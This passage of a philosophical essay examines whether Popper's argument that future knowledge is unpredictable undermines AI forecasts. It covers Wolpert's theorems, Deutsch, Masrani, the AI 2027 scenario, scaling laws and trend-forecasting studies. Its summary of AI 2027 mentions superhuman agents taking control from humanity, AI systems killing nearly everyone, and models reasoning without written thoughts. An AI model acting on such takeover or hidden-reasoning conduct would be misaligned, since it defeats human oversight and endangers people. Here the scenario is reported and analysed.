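Rummens and Cuypers built their stronger result on work from the 1960s and 1970s. The brain scientist Donald MacKay argued that even if the brain were as mechanical as a clock, a person who learned a prediction about his own decision would enter a new brain state that the prediction had not accounted for. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, considered people who want to prove a predictor wrong. P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans pointed out that a simple machine could also prove a predictor wrong, so the argument doesn't depend on human nature.

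A few cheap electronic parts are enough to build a device that outputs 1 when its input is 0, and 0 when its input is 1. Suppose a predictor with unlimited information and computing power has to announce at 11:59 what the device will output at noon, and the announcement becomes the device's input.

The device outputs the opposite of the prediction it is given. A prediction of 0 produces an output of 1, and a prediction of 1 produces an output of 0, so neither prediction can be correct. Giving the predictor a full description of the device doesn't help. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

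Making the predictor faster doesn't help, though some early critics thought it would. They thought a fast enough predictor could work out how the device would respond, then how it would respond to the corrected prediction, and so on. But the predictor has to give its prediction at 11:59, which leaves the device a full minute to react, and waiting until the device can no longer react would hardly count as predicting.

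Whether a prediction comes true depends on how the device works as well as on whether the prediction is announced to it. If the device copied whatever it was told, then A = P, and every announced prediction would come true. So predicting something that will learn of the prediction isn't always impossible.

Takács seems to overlook this when she extends MacKay's argument to self-prediction. She imagines a man called Peter whose computer monitors his brain and shows him his future decision. She argues that reading the screen changes his brain, so the prediction is no longer reliable and Peter can never predict his own decisions. But a changed brain can still make the same decision. If Peter reads that he will order coffee and he still wants coffee, the prediction is correct. Takács has shown only that Peter *could* defeat the prediction if he wanted to, not that he can never predict what he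 will do.

Scriven's version doesn't require an announcement, because he supposes that the person has all the predictor's information and can work out what it implies. The person calculates the prediction for himself and then does something else. Scriven concludes that the information must imply either a false prediction or none at all. But Rummens and Cuypers argue that in a deterministic world the full facts do imply what the person will do. The predictor can't draw that conclusion, because drawing it is a physical event that helps determine what happens.

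### Inside and outside the universe

The difference between an embedded predictor and an external one comes down to counting equations. Suppose that the universe is deterministic and that its initial state is U₀. The laws of nature then fix both the announced prediction and the device's output:

- P = g(U₀)
- A = h(U₀)

An external predictor makes its own prediction, P\*, which is not an event in the universe. The prediction is correct if P\* = A. This gives three equations in three unknowns, which the external predictor can always satisfy. For example, if the embedded predictor stops computing and outputs 0 by default, the external predictor can calculate that P = 0 and A = 1, so P\* = 1.

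The embedded predictor needs P = A instead. This adds a third equation for two unknowns that the laws of nature have already fixed. The equation may happen to hold, but nothing guarantees it, and with this device it can't.

The paradox doesn't show that determinism is false, because everything in the example is determined and an external predictor would foresee it. According to Takács, Popper wanted to conclude that the universe as a whole is indeterministic. His successors did refute the doctrine he called scientific determinism, as long as it requires a predictor that is inside the world and can predict everything.

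Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, adds a reason why no embedded predictor could have perfect information. To derive what happens next, it has to know everything that could have an influence, and no amount of observation can establish that nothing has been left out. For example, relativity rules out signals faster than light, and light from the Sun takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth. If an eruption took place on the Sun four minutes ago, nobody here can know about it yet, but it will affect us in another four minutes or more.

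### Wolpert's theorem

David Wolpert, a computer scientist trained in physics, put this in a much more general form. *Physical limits of inference* (2007) assumes nothing about the laws of nature or how powerful the predictor is. His later paper, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), gives a simpler version.

Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe. Wolpert defines an "inference device" as a pair of functions on U. The setup function X(u) gives the device's configuration in history u, including the question it is set up to answer. The conclusion function Y(u) gives its answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. Let Γ(u) be some quantity, such as tomorrow's weather. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is Γ equal to γ?" In other words, in every history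 with that setup, Y = 1 exactly when Γ = γ.

Wolpert's first theorem is that for every device there is some quantity it can't infer. One such quantity is the device's own answer. To infer it, the device would need a setup in which it answers yes exactly when its answer is no, which is impossible.

His second theorem is that two independent devices, which he calls Bob and Alice, can't both infer each other. Independent means that any setup of one is compatible with any setup of the other. If each could infer the other, somebody could ask Bob whether Alice will answer yes, and ask Alice whether Bob will answer no. Bob's answer would have to be the same as Alice's, and Alice's would have to be the opposite of Bob's. However capable the devices are, one of them must be wrong.

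The second theorem comes closer to the claim Popper wanted to make about societies, since it concerns predictors that try to predict one another. But it is weaker than his conclusion, because Wolpert's theorem still allows one device among any number of independent devices to infer all the others.

Wolpert shows that the theorems apply to observing the present and remembering the past as much as to predicting the future, and even to a device that gives its answer after the event. So no memory is infallible on every question either. Nobody concludes from this that historians can't find out what happened, so it's hard to see how the theorems alone could show that forecasters can't predict what will happen.

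The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was not very impressed by the theorem. In Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, he says it "always seemed pretty obvious" to him that being part of the universe limits what you can predict about it, and he doubts that Laplace would have disagreed. But he thinks spelling out the assumptions is often useful. His view seems about right. The theorem assumes so little that it applies very generally, but for that reason we can learn little from it about any particular forecast.

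### What a predictor can still foresee

These results rule out a predictor that is part of the world and guaranteed to answer every question about it correctly, including questions about its own answers. Popper also needed to show that the questions a predictor can't answer include the important ones about future science.

Wolpert proved that every device fails on some question, but also that for any single quantity, some device can infer it. He says the limits are often irrelevant because people usually want answers to particular questions, not all possible ones. Scriven compares his own result to Gödel's theorem, since better information makes new predictions possible but each improvement leaves some further prediction impossible to make. This is compatible with being able to predict most of what matters.

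A bystander can often predict what the official predictor can't. Anyone who hears the announcement at 11:59 knows the device's output a minute early, as long as the device doesn't react to the bystander too. Scriven showed that a contrary person with n options can be sure of proving at most n − 1 predictors wrong, since n predictors could between them name every option. For example, if there are only two options, two predictors who disagree can't both be wrong.

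A forecaster can also avoid the problem by keeping the forecast secret, or by predicting things that forecasts don't affect. Ismael's examples of such things are cosmology and how lower temperatures will affect the tides in New Zealand. She thinks predictions are very disruptive in social life, where published polls influence who votes and investors act on each other's expectations.

Even when publishing a forecast changes the outcome, a forecaster can sometimes allow for the effect. Suppose that a candidate's supporters are more likely to stay at home if she looks likely to win. If a pollster publishes a forecast that she will get a share p of the vote, she actually gets 0.60 − 0.20p. A published forecast of 60 percent would then give her 48 percent, but a forecast of 50 percent would give her exactly 50 percent. The economists Herbert Simon, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in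 1954 that such a forecast exists whenever people's response to forecasts has no sudden jumps. The pollster still has to know how people respond, which is the hard part in practice. The contrary device makes every forecast it is given wrong only because it jumps from one output to the other with nothing in between.

Wolpert makes a related complaint about earlier writers on the paradox, one of whom claimed that a prediction about a person can't account for the effect of that person learning it. Wolpert replies that engineers refuted this long ago, since they design control systems that allow for their own effects.

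Vaguer predictions are safer too. Scriven points out that if a contrary person has many options, we can be fairly confident that he won't choose a particular one, although we can't say which he will choose. But Scriven thinks that even statistical predictions can be defeated. If someone predicts that a person will choose from the first half of a list r percent of the time, he says, the person can do so 100 − r percent of the time instead. This works for most values of r but fails at 50, because 100 − 50 is also 50. To be certain of escaping, the person would need a rule that changes abruptly, such as always choosing from the first half when the forecast is 50 percent or less and never doing so otherwise.

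Scientific discovery doesn't much resemble the contrary device, which was built to defeat every announced prediction. Scientists don't usually try to avoid making the discoveries others expect, and sometimes a forecast makes a discovery more likely, as with the Higgs boson. So a society can't be certain of everything it will know, but Popper and his successors didn't prove that it can't predict much of it approximately, with some probability, or in part.

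## How is the argument used against AI forecasts?

Most people who use Popper's argument against AI forecasts are critical rationalists. Like Popper, they believe that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism, not by induction from data. Many of them learned the argument from David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of quantum computing. Deutsch's version differs from Popper's in a way that matters for AI.

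### Prediction and prophecy

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch calls a claim about the future a prediction if it follows from a good explanation, and a prophecy if it is about something nobody can know yet. A good explanation is hard to vary while still explaining what it is supposed to explain. An astronomer who predicts the date of an eclipse relies on a theory of gravitation that she couldn't change much without getting other things wrong, whereas an astrologer can adjust his theory to fit any outcome.

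The Times Higher Education review of David Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* traces prophecy to an inability to imagine future knowledge. Popper similarly complained that historicists lack imagination. One of Deutsch's examples is the physicist Albert Michelson, who said in 1894 that physicists had already discovered all the more important fundamental laws. Röntgen noticed X-rays the next year, and relativity and quantum mechanics followed.

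Popper objected to unconditional claims about history that don't follow from conditional ones. Deutsch instead judges a claim by what supports it. In Walker's interview *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch agrees that legitimate predictions are those that rely on good explanations, and adds that even these are only conjectures whose rivals have failed criticism.

In the same interview, Deutsch explains why the future of civilisation is unpredictable, using the example of someone forecasting energy production in 1900. The forecaster would leave out nuclear power, since physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and didn't know that it could supply energy. If he somehow learned that nuclear power was coming, he might conclude that people would burn much less coal and oil after 1950, so the planet wouldn't warm. He would be wrong again, because he could not have foreseen that an environmental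 movement would turn people against nuclear power. Deutsch therefore counts political and moral ideas as "knowledge", even mistaken ones, while Popper's second statement was only about science.

Deutsch makes the argument much broader by saying that nobody can know which parts of the future new knowledge will affect, since people might one day want to move Mars. He doesn't conclude that predicting Mars's orbit is useless, because our best explanations imply that moving it would take extreme new powers. The same explanations imply that people are already changing the atmosphere and will change it more. A commenter on *Is P(Doom) Meaningful* calls the claim that long-term prediction is basically impossible "More Deutsch than Popper", which seems right.

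But Deutsch allows some forecasts that one might expect him to reject. He praises *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, by the dissident Andrei Amalrik, for its explanatory arguments for why the Soviet system could not last. Deutsch says Amalrik was only five years out, or seven if we count to the formal end of the Soviet Union in 1991. Amalrik made a dated, large-scale historical forecast, and he got an important part of it wrong, since he expected a war with China to bring about the collapse. If this counts as a prediction, Deutsch's distinction can't by itself exclude a dated forecast of AGI. It excludes only forecasts without a good explanation, so critics have to show that AI forecasters don't have one.

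In Deutsch and Siskin's recorded talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch argues that progress in AI is not progress towards AGI, and that AGI is very hard to build and shows no sign of being close. He regards an AGI as a person, meaning a "universal explainer" that could in principle create and understand any explanation. On this view, today's AI systems do something different in kind, so improvements in them are no evidence of when an AGI will arrive.

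### Masrani and the final stage of history

In "A Case Against Strong Longtermism" (2020), the machine-learning researcher Vaden Masrani used the argument against longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the very distant future matter more than their effects now. Many longtermists therefore think that preventing an AI catastrophe is one of the best ways to give money. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill had suggested in a draft paper that we can often ignore, at first, an action's effects over the next 100 or even 1,000 years. Masrani cited Popper's preface as showing that nobody can predict humanity's long-term future.

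He discussed superintelligence at more length in the 2021 sequel, *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*. He says longtermists believe in a "Law of Inevitable Technological Progress", under which GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was one step closer to superintelligence than GPT-2. He argues that they treat superintelligence as Marx treated communism, as the inevitable final stage of history, which everyone has a duty to help bring about with as little suffering as possible. In this view, poverty and disease look like trivial problems that a superintelligence will solve later.

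Masrani finds the same pattern in *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord wants humanity first to make itself safe from extinction, then to spend a long time working out what the best future would be, and only then to bring it about. Masrani treats Ord's line "The rest can wait" as an instruction to drop everything else. But in the passage he quotes, "the rest" most naturally means the later steps of Ord's plan, not helping today's poor.

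The comparison with Marx is partly fair. Someone who believes that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does will feel some of the moral pressure that Popper felt as a young Communist, and will be tempted to discount present harms. But Ord's three steps are a plan rather than a prophecy, though the plan may still be a bad one. He does not think history leads to a good ending. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, and he wrote the book because he thinks humanity may never reach the later steps.

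Masrani also writes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects the technological singularity sometime around 2040–2050. This probably comes from a survey that Bostrom ran with Vincent Müller. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by about then, which is very different from predicting that it will arrive then. Masrani expected critics to reply that they deal in expected values, not predictions, and he thinks expected values mostly confuse people who haven't learned to use them. Whether Popper's argument also applies to probabilities is a separate question.

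His own account of what the argument covers is narrower than his examples. He accepts that people can extrapolate trends for a while, and he says that Popper's proof concerns only long-term predictions about the future of the human species. Yet he gives "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction. That is a claim about a technology within one lifetime. To show that it is nonsense, he would need to show that AGI depends on discoveries nobody can foresee, and the preface has nothing to say about that. (He also argued with the longtermist Max Daniel about whether AI forecasts differ in kind from climate forecasts, which depends on what one can do with trends.)

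### *AI 2027*

In April 2025, forecasters published *AI 2027*, which gave the critics a more detailed forecast to argue against. It is a month-by-month story about the next few years of AI. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI over safety concerns. According to Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, the story ends with superhuman agents able to take control from humanity.

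The story follows an invented company, OpenBrain, that wants to automate its own research. It trains a series of systems, each of which helps to build the next:

- Agent-1 speeds up the company's work on better algorithms by about half.
- Agent-3, in early 2027, writes code better than any human.
- Agent-4, later that year, does AI research better than any human.
- Agent-5, by the end of the year, is superintelligent.

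*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, AI systems with goals of their own kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, people slow down in time, and only a small group of them keeps control. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's post on Astral Codex Ten, humanity starts colonising space around 2030.

Some of the steps in AI 2027 need only more computing power and training, but others need research breakthroughs. AI 2027 describes two for March 2027. One lets a model pass its internal signals back to itself, so that it can reason without writing its thoughts in words. The other is a cycle in which a model works slowly to get good answers and the company then trains a faster model to produce the same answers directly. Researchers had published versions of both ideas months or years before AI 2027 came out. AI 2027 therefore forecasts that known ideas will work on a large scale, much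 as physicists described the Higgs boson before anyone had found it. Popper's informal argument doesn't rule out this kind of forecast.

The later steps are different, because AI 2027 can't say what Agent-4 would discover, only that it would make discoveries very quickly. AI 2027 can forecast that discoveries will happen, and how fast, without contradicting itself. But it needs a reason for that forecast, and the reason it gives is mostly that each system will speed up work on the next.

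The *AI 2027* team is less certain than its dated story suggests. Astral Codex Ten reports that while the team was writing, Kokotajlo's median date for the "intelligence explosion", the point at which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, moved from 2027 to 2028. The team kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely year. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from MIRI, a research institute that considers superintelligence extremely dangerous, says that nobody associated with the project is more than 95 percent sure of transformative AI within twenty years. If so, *AI 2027* is not a prophecy in Popper's sense, although many people will read it as one.

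### Hall's critique

Brett Hall, an Australian critical rationalist who hosts a podcast about Deutsch's ideas, criticised *AI 2027* in a long series of videos. He made a shorter version of his case in a 2025 conference talk, later released in extended form as *AI and Philosophy of Science*. He writes that "it is simply assumed" that some version of "Bayesian reasoning" is how AI will create knowledge. A Bayesian reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability and adjusts it as evidence comes in. Hall considers this assumption a misconception, and he finds it throughout *AI 2027*, the work of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the arguments of people who want AI to go faster. He blames it on a field in which almost nobody considers the philosophy of science relevant.

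Hall argues that AI systems, as their builders understand them, can't make discoveries. This differs from Popper's 1957 argument that people can't foresee discoveries, although Hall's talk also covers prophecy and inevitability. The two claims can be combined. If machines can't create explanations, humans have to come up with whatever is missing for AGI, and nobody can foresee what they will come up with.

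Hall's claim about *AI 2027* seems too strong. *AI 2027* forecasts that systems trained on research tasks will get better at research, which could be true even if everyone involved had a bad theory of how research works. If Popper was right that all discovery is conjecture and criticism, an AI system that made a discovery would have made it that way, whatever its builders believed. Hall needs to show that such systems can't do this, not just that their builders are Bayesians.

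One critic, who feared AI for about ten years until Deutsch's work changed his mind, has restated the case in a form closer to Popper's, borrowing many of Hall's examples. He argues that *AI 2027* treats the growth of knowledge as something that can be extrapolated, and that any account of the path technology will take is prophecy, however many statistics it contains. He also rejects the defence that *AI 2027* might be wrong only about the timing, because this still assumes that the outcome is inevitable.

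He's right about that defence. Bukharin defended Marxism in much the same way, claiming to know the direction of events but not their dates, which made his view harder to test but no better supported. Popper noticed that historicists excuse vague forecasts by pointing to their scope and significance. But the objection works only against people who are sure that AGI will come, not against those who say it probably will and admit they may be wrong about more than the date.

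### How close is a discovery?

Critical rationalists sometimes use Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem to show that even the person about to make a discovery can't tell how close it is. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat claimed around 1637 to have a proof, and nobody found one for more than 350 years.

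On the morning of 19 September 1994, Andrew Wiles was close to giving up on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when he took a last look at why his method had failed and suddenly saw how to fix the proof. Nobody knew more about the problem, yet he couldn't tell whether the answer was minutes or decades away. The argument goes that if Wiles couldn't judge how far he was from proving a precisely stated theorem, AI researchers can't judge how far they are from AGI, which has no agreed definition.

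Wiles had announced a proof in June 1993, but it turned out to have a serious gap. Within fifteen months, he wrongly believed first that he had finished and then, shortly before he succeeded, that he had failed.

Still, the example shows only that nobody could have picked the day, or perhaps the year, of Wiles's proof. Some estimates of the date could be better than others, because mathematicians knew things about the problem that didn't depend on how Wiles felt. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet proved that Fermat's theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, which many people cared about for other reasons. Wiles started work as soon as he heard. Many mathematicians thought that conjecture was out of reach too, but someone in 1987 had better reason to expect a proof within a few decades than someone in 1887. An opponent might also object that Wiles wasn't trying to estimate anything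 that morning and that he kept going. This objection seems weaker, since he was deciding whether to carry on and needed at least a rough idea of his chances.

The computer scientist Erik Larson reaches a similar conclusion about AGI in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), using MacIntyre's version of the wheel story. He argues that human intelligence depends on what the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction, which is guessing an explanation for something surprising. Someone who sees a wet street may guess that it rained, but will guess that a pipe burst if only one side of the street is wet. Larson thinks AI systems work by induction from data and that nobody knows how to program abduction. If he is right, forecasting human-level AI means forecasting an idea that nobody can yet describe, like forecasting the wheel before anyone had thought of it.

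Larson's version is better than most because he says what he thinks is missing, so others can check whether he is right. They need to keep checking, since he wrote before ChatGPT and the systems that followed it. But he has the same difficulty as MacIntyre, whose story shows only that nobody could have described the wheel in advance. Larson also needs to claim that nobody can estimate when a missing idea will arrive, and Wiles's experience supports that more than the wheel does.

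### Two objections that are not Popper's

Some recent critics of AI forecasts sound like Popper, but their concern is the effects of forecasting. Soon after *AI 2027* came out, Saffron Huang objected that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately is "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted* takes up her objection out of concern for human agency. If people come to believe that a race to superintelligence will happen, they may behave in ways that make it happen. A commenter in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* notes that *AI 2027* has a footnote in which its authors hope that what they describe will not happen, but a forecast can influence people whatever its authors hope.

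The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz makes a broader case in her book *Prophecy*, published in April 2026, where she compares today's technology executives to the oracles of ancient Greece. In Véliz and Green's podcast episode *Prophecy* (2026), she explains that an executive who announces that everyone will soon use AI for everything is trying to sell a product, not describe the world, and people who believe him will buy it and so make his forecast come true. In the book she calls such predictions "power moves disguised as quests for knowledge". She also gives the example of hiring software. If every employer uses similar software and it rejects someone, that person doesn't get a job, and the software company can claim that its prediction was correct.

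Véliz worries about forecasts that succeed because people believe them, which is almost the reverse of Popper's argument that historical forecasts fail because nobody knows what people will discover. If she's right about the executive, he can predict quite well, and our objection to him should be moral and political. Popper shared Véliz's worry, since the Communists' claim that socialism was inevitable helped to recruit him, but his five statements don't depend on it.

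Véliz also argues that nobody can know the future. She says all data is about the past, so machine learning has to assume that the future will resemble it, which is close to the critical rationalists' complaint about induction. She also claims there are no facts about the future, because it doesn't exist yet. Martin Cohen, reviewing the book in The Philosopher's *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), replies that two plus two will still be four tomorrow and that the sun will rise in the east. Véliz doesn't seem to apply the claim strictly herself. She checks the weather forecast, accepts predictions about populations, and says we are very far from building AI that is much smarter than people, which is a judgement about how far off a discovery is. Her advice to prepare for many outcomes and not to rely on a single forecast is sensible, but it doesn't depend on there being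 no facts about the future.

### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets out every step of the argument from Popper to AI. The best version seems to be the following.

1. Nobody can build AGI without new explanatory knowledge, such as an understanding of how people create explanations. (An empirical claim about AI. Popper's argument doesn't supply it.)
2. Nobody can foresee the content of new explanatory knowledge by rational methods. (Popper's second statement, limited to content.)
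3. Nobody who can't foresee the content of this knowledge can tell when people will acquire it. (The claim that the Wiles example supports.)
4. Therefore nobody can foresee the date of AGI. (From 1, 2 and 3.)
5. The dangers of AGI depend on how it works, and so on the same knowledge. (Another claim about AI.)
6. Therefore nobody can foresee the dangers of AGI. (From 1, 2 and 5.)

The argument depends mostly on premise 1. Critical rationalists often defend it with Deutsch's maxim that if you can't program something, you haven't understood it. The maxim implies that we can program whatever we understand, but it doesn't imply that we must understand a thing to produce it. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes, and engineers built working steam engines before physicists had a theory of heat. Evolution produced human minds without understanding anything.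 People who train neural networks don't write out the abilities the networks acquire, so it's at least possible that they could produce a universal explainer in the same way. Critical rationalists compare this hope to the old belief that maggots arise from rotting meat. They may be right, but we'd have to find out by studying AI systems, because an argument about the logic of prediction can't settle it.

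Defining AGI as a universal explainer in Deutsch's sense would make premise 1 easier to defend, but the conclusion would then be less relevant to the forecasts people are arguing over. *AI 2027* warns about systems that can do AI research, break into computers and design weapons. If a system could do those things without being a universal explainer, it could be extremely dangerous without being an AGI under this definition, and neither statement 4 nor 6 would apply to it.

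Premise 5 is also doubtful, given the history of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in a novel published in 1914. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard worked out that a chain reaction could release enormous amounts of energy if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. He did not know which element would do this, and nobody discovered nuclear fission until the end of 1938. But he already understood the danger well enough to have the British government keep his patent secret.

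Critical rationalists reply that Szilard already knew about most of the relevant discoveries, including the neutron, which James Chadwick had found in 1932, and that nobody could have made the same forecast in 1839. That seems true, but in saying it they concede that a well-informed person can sometimes foresee what a discovery will do, and how dangerous it will be, years before anyone makes it. Whether AI researchers today are more like Szilard in 1933 or a physicist in 1839 depends on how much they still have to discover, which brings us back to premise 1.

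## Can AI trends be extrapolated without foreseeing the discoveries behind them?

Many AI forecasters plot a quantity, such as the computing power that companies use to train their largest models or the length of the tasks that models can finish, and extend the line without mentioning any particular invention. They can reply to Popper that they don't need to know which inventions will continue the trend, just as someone in 1955 could expect cheaper calls across the Atlantic without knowing whether copper cables or satellites would carry them.

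Moore's law is the usual example of predicting the combined result of decades of inventions without foreseeing the inventions themselves. In 1975 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, and for roughly the next forty years it did. Chip makers kept up this pace with methods that nobody could have described in 1975. For example, they now print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which they produce by firing a laser at tiny drops of molten tin.

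Total progress can be steadier than the discoveries behind it because good and bad luck partly cancel out. If a year's progress is the sum of n independent improvements of similar size, the percentage variation in the total is 1/√n times that of a single improvement, so the total of a hundred improvements is ten times steadier than any one of them. This doesn't help when progress depends on one large idea. For example, nobody could have predicted the date of Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem from the number of pages published about the theorem.

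### When trends stop

Popper would object that the forecaster is mistaking a trend for a law, and the history of chips also supports this objection. Processors got faster as transistor counts grew, and in 2000 Intel expected the design of its new Pentium 4 to reach 10 gigahertz eventually, but it never reached 4. Engineers had kept heat under control by lowering the voltage each time they shrank the transistors. Once transistors were small enough to leak a lot of current, they couldn't lower the voltage much further, and faster chips would have overheated.

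The curve for processor speed showed no sign of this, but people who understood the condition behind it expected trouble. Pat Gelsinger, then a senior Intel engineer, said in 2001 that chips on the existing path would soon give off as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor. Popper recommended this kind of reasoning in the passage that Farnam Street reprints, where he says that anyone who wants to find the true conditions of a trend has to keep trying to imagine conditions under which it would disappear.

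It's less clear that AI forecasters fail to do this. Masrani attributes to longtermists a "Law of Inevitable Technological Progress", but he doesn't quote anyone who states such a law. Marcuse had the same trouble with Popper's book. He writes in *Historical Laws* that he often stopped to ask who had actually held the view Popper was so efficiently destroying. Max Daniel, the longtermist Masrani was answering, stated his trends conditionally. He said that if Moore's law continued, we could buy as much computing power as a brain has for a certain price by a certain year.

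### The argument about climate

Daniel had brought up climate change because most people accept that we should plan for it, although the climate in 2100 depends on a lot of future knowledge. Nobody knows how good batteries will be by then, or whether anyone will have a cheap way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Daniel argued that if Popper's argument doesn't make climate policy pointless, it doesn't make work on AI safety pointless either. He thought the two problems "differ in degree but not in kind". When another commenter objected that nobody has yet observed human-level AI, he replied that nobody has observed six degrees of global warming either.

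Masrani answered in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* that climate and AI forecasts do differ in kind, because climate forecasts rest on laws and AI forecasts rest only on trends. The law of gravitation lets astronomers predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061. Climate scientists rely on the greenhouse effect and on the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, which implies that warmer air can hold more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas. Masrani asked what the corresponding laws are for longtermist predictions.

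Physics alone is not enough to forecast the climate. Scientists can use physical laws to estimate roughly how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, but they also need to know how much people will emit, which no law of physics covers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change therefore considered several emissions scenarios in its 2021 report. Its best estimate for the end of the century was 1.4°C of warming since the late nineteenth century if countries cut emissions very quickly, and 4.4°C if emissions kept rising steeply. The gap between those estimates is larger than the panel's range of uncertainty for either scenario, so the most important unknown about the climate in 2100 is what people will do.

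In Popper's terms, climate scientists make conditional predictions. Daniel is right that an unconditional forecast for 2100 also requires a forecast of emissions, which depends on trends in population, wealth and the price of solar panels. As Masrani points out, though, climate scientists have a well-tested theory connecting emissions to warming, whereas nobody has a comparable theory connecting computing power to the abilities of an AI system, let alone to the danger it poses. This difference seems bigger than Daniel allows, whether we call it one of degree or of kind.

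Masrani weakens his own example, climate science, in an appendix. Drawing on the forecaster Nate Silver, he argues that forecasts eighty or a hundred years ahead are basically meaningless because climatologists lack the information needed to make them. He also cites a 2008 survey in which only 19 percent of climate scientists thought their models did a good job of showing sea levels fifty years ahead. If he's right, climate science is a weak example of successful long-range prediction, and he is left with modest claims, such as that more greenhouse gas will cause more warming.

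Daniel and Masrani also disagreed about two well-known forecasts of disaster, *The Population Bomb* (1968) and *The Limits to Growth* (1972). Daniel thought they showed what happens when people plan around only the well-defined parts of the future, while Masrani thought they showed what happens when people treat trends as laws. Neither description fits the first book very well. In it, Paul Ehrlich expected hundreds of millions of people to starve in the 1970s. The population kept growing in that decade much as he expected, but he was wrong that mass starvation would follow, because farmers adopted new varieties of wheat and rice that gave far larger harvests.

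*The Limits to Growth* said that the limits would become evident by 2072 if growth trends did not change, and that people could change them. Because these conclusions are conditional, the book is a poor example of treating a trend as a law.

AI forecasters could easily repeat Ehrlich's mistake, for example by correctly predicting that computing power will grow tenfold but misjudging what companies will be able to do with it.

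### Scaling laws

The closest thing AI researchers have to a law connecting inputs with results is a scaling law, a formula for how a model's errors shrink as its developers use more resources. Hoffmann and colleagues, a team at Google's AI company DeepMind, gave the best-known version in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Lower is better.
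- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- D is the amount of training text, counted in tokens (words or parts of words).
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict perfectly what a writer will put next.
- A, B, α and β are constants that the team estimated from more than 400 training runs.

Their estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. Multiplying both the parameters and the text by ten takes about a hundred times as much computation and lowers the loss to about 1.81.

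Developers can predict losses surprisingly well this way. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. It did not need to foresee any discovery, because it was going to train GPT-4 with the same method on a larger scale.

But people can't tell from a loss of 1.81 whether the model can prove theorems or plan a cyberattack. They have to test it. The formula also covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2024, companies have got much of their progress from a later stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Someone who had only the 2022 formula could not have known how much this would help.

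The formula isn't a law in Popper's sense either, since its constants change with the design of the model and the kind of text. The constants are also hard to estimate. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to data from the same experiments in 2024, they got a value for B about five times as large. Still, the formula gives a conditional prediction of the kind Popper accepted: if a company trains a model of a certain size on a certain amount of text by a known method, the loss will be close to a certain number.

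### Putting error bars on a trend

Whether trends in general can be trusted at all is partly an empirical question. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, concede that forecasting innovation "might seem to be an oxymoron", then test how well it works. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, beer and DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen.

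They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, changes each year by a constant amount μ plus a random shock n:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Shocks accumulate in this model. If a shortage makes solar panels more expensive this year, the model's forecast is that the price will fall at the usual rate from the new, higher level, not return to the old line. A forecaster who assumes that prices will return to a straight line fitted through the whole record will therefore be too confident.

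Farmer and Lafond work out how large the errors should be. Suppose the forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and then forecasts τ years ahead. The average squared error, measured in units of the technology's own year-to-year variance, should be

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimate of μ. With m = 5, the result is 2.4 for one year ahead and 60 for ten years ahead. The typical error is the square root of this, so it is five times as large at ten years as at one.

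From each possible date in the past, they then forecast later costs using only six years of data and checked the results. They made more than 6,000 forecasts, up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon about as the formula implies, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. To match them, Farmer and Lafond had to assume that part of each year's shock carries over into the next. They chose the strength of this effect to fit the errors, so the match in overall size is not independent evidence, though a single value worked for all twenty horizons.

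Some trends in the results broke, but not often or sharply enough to make the forecasts useless, even though the forecasters knew only the technologies' past costs. These results are probably the best evidence for the reply to Popper. The price of solar modules had fallen by about 10 percent a year, and Farmer and Lafond estimated only about a 5 percent chance that it would be at least as high in 2030 as in 2013.

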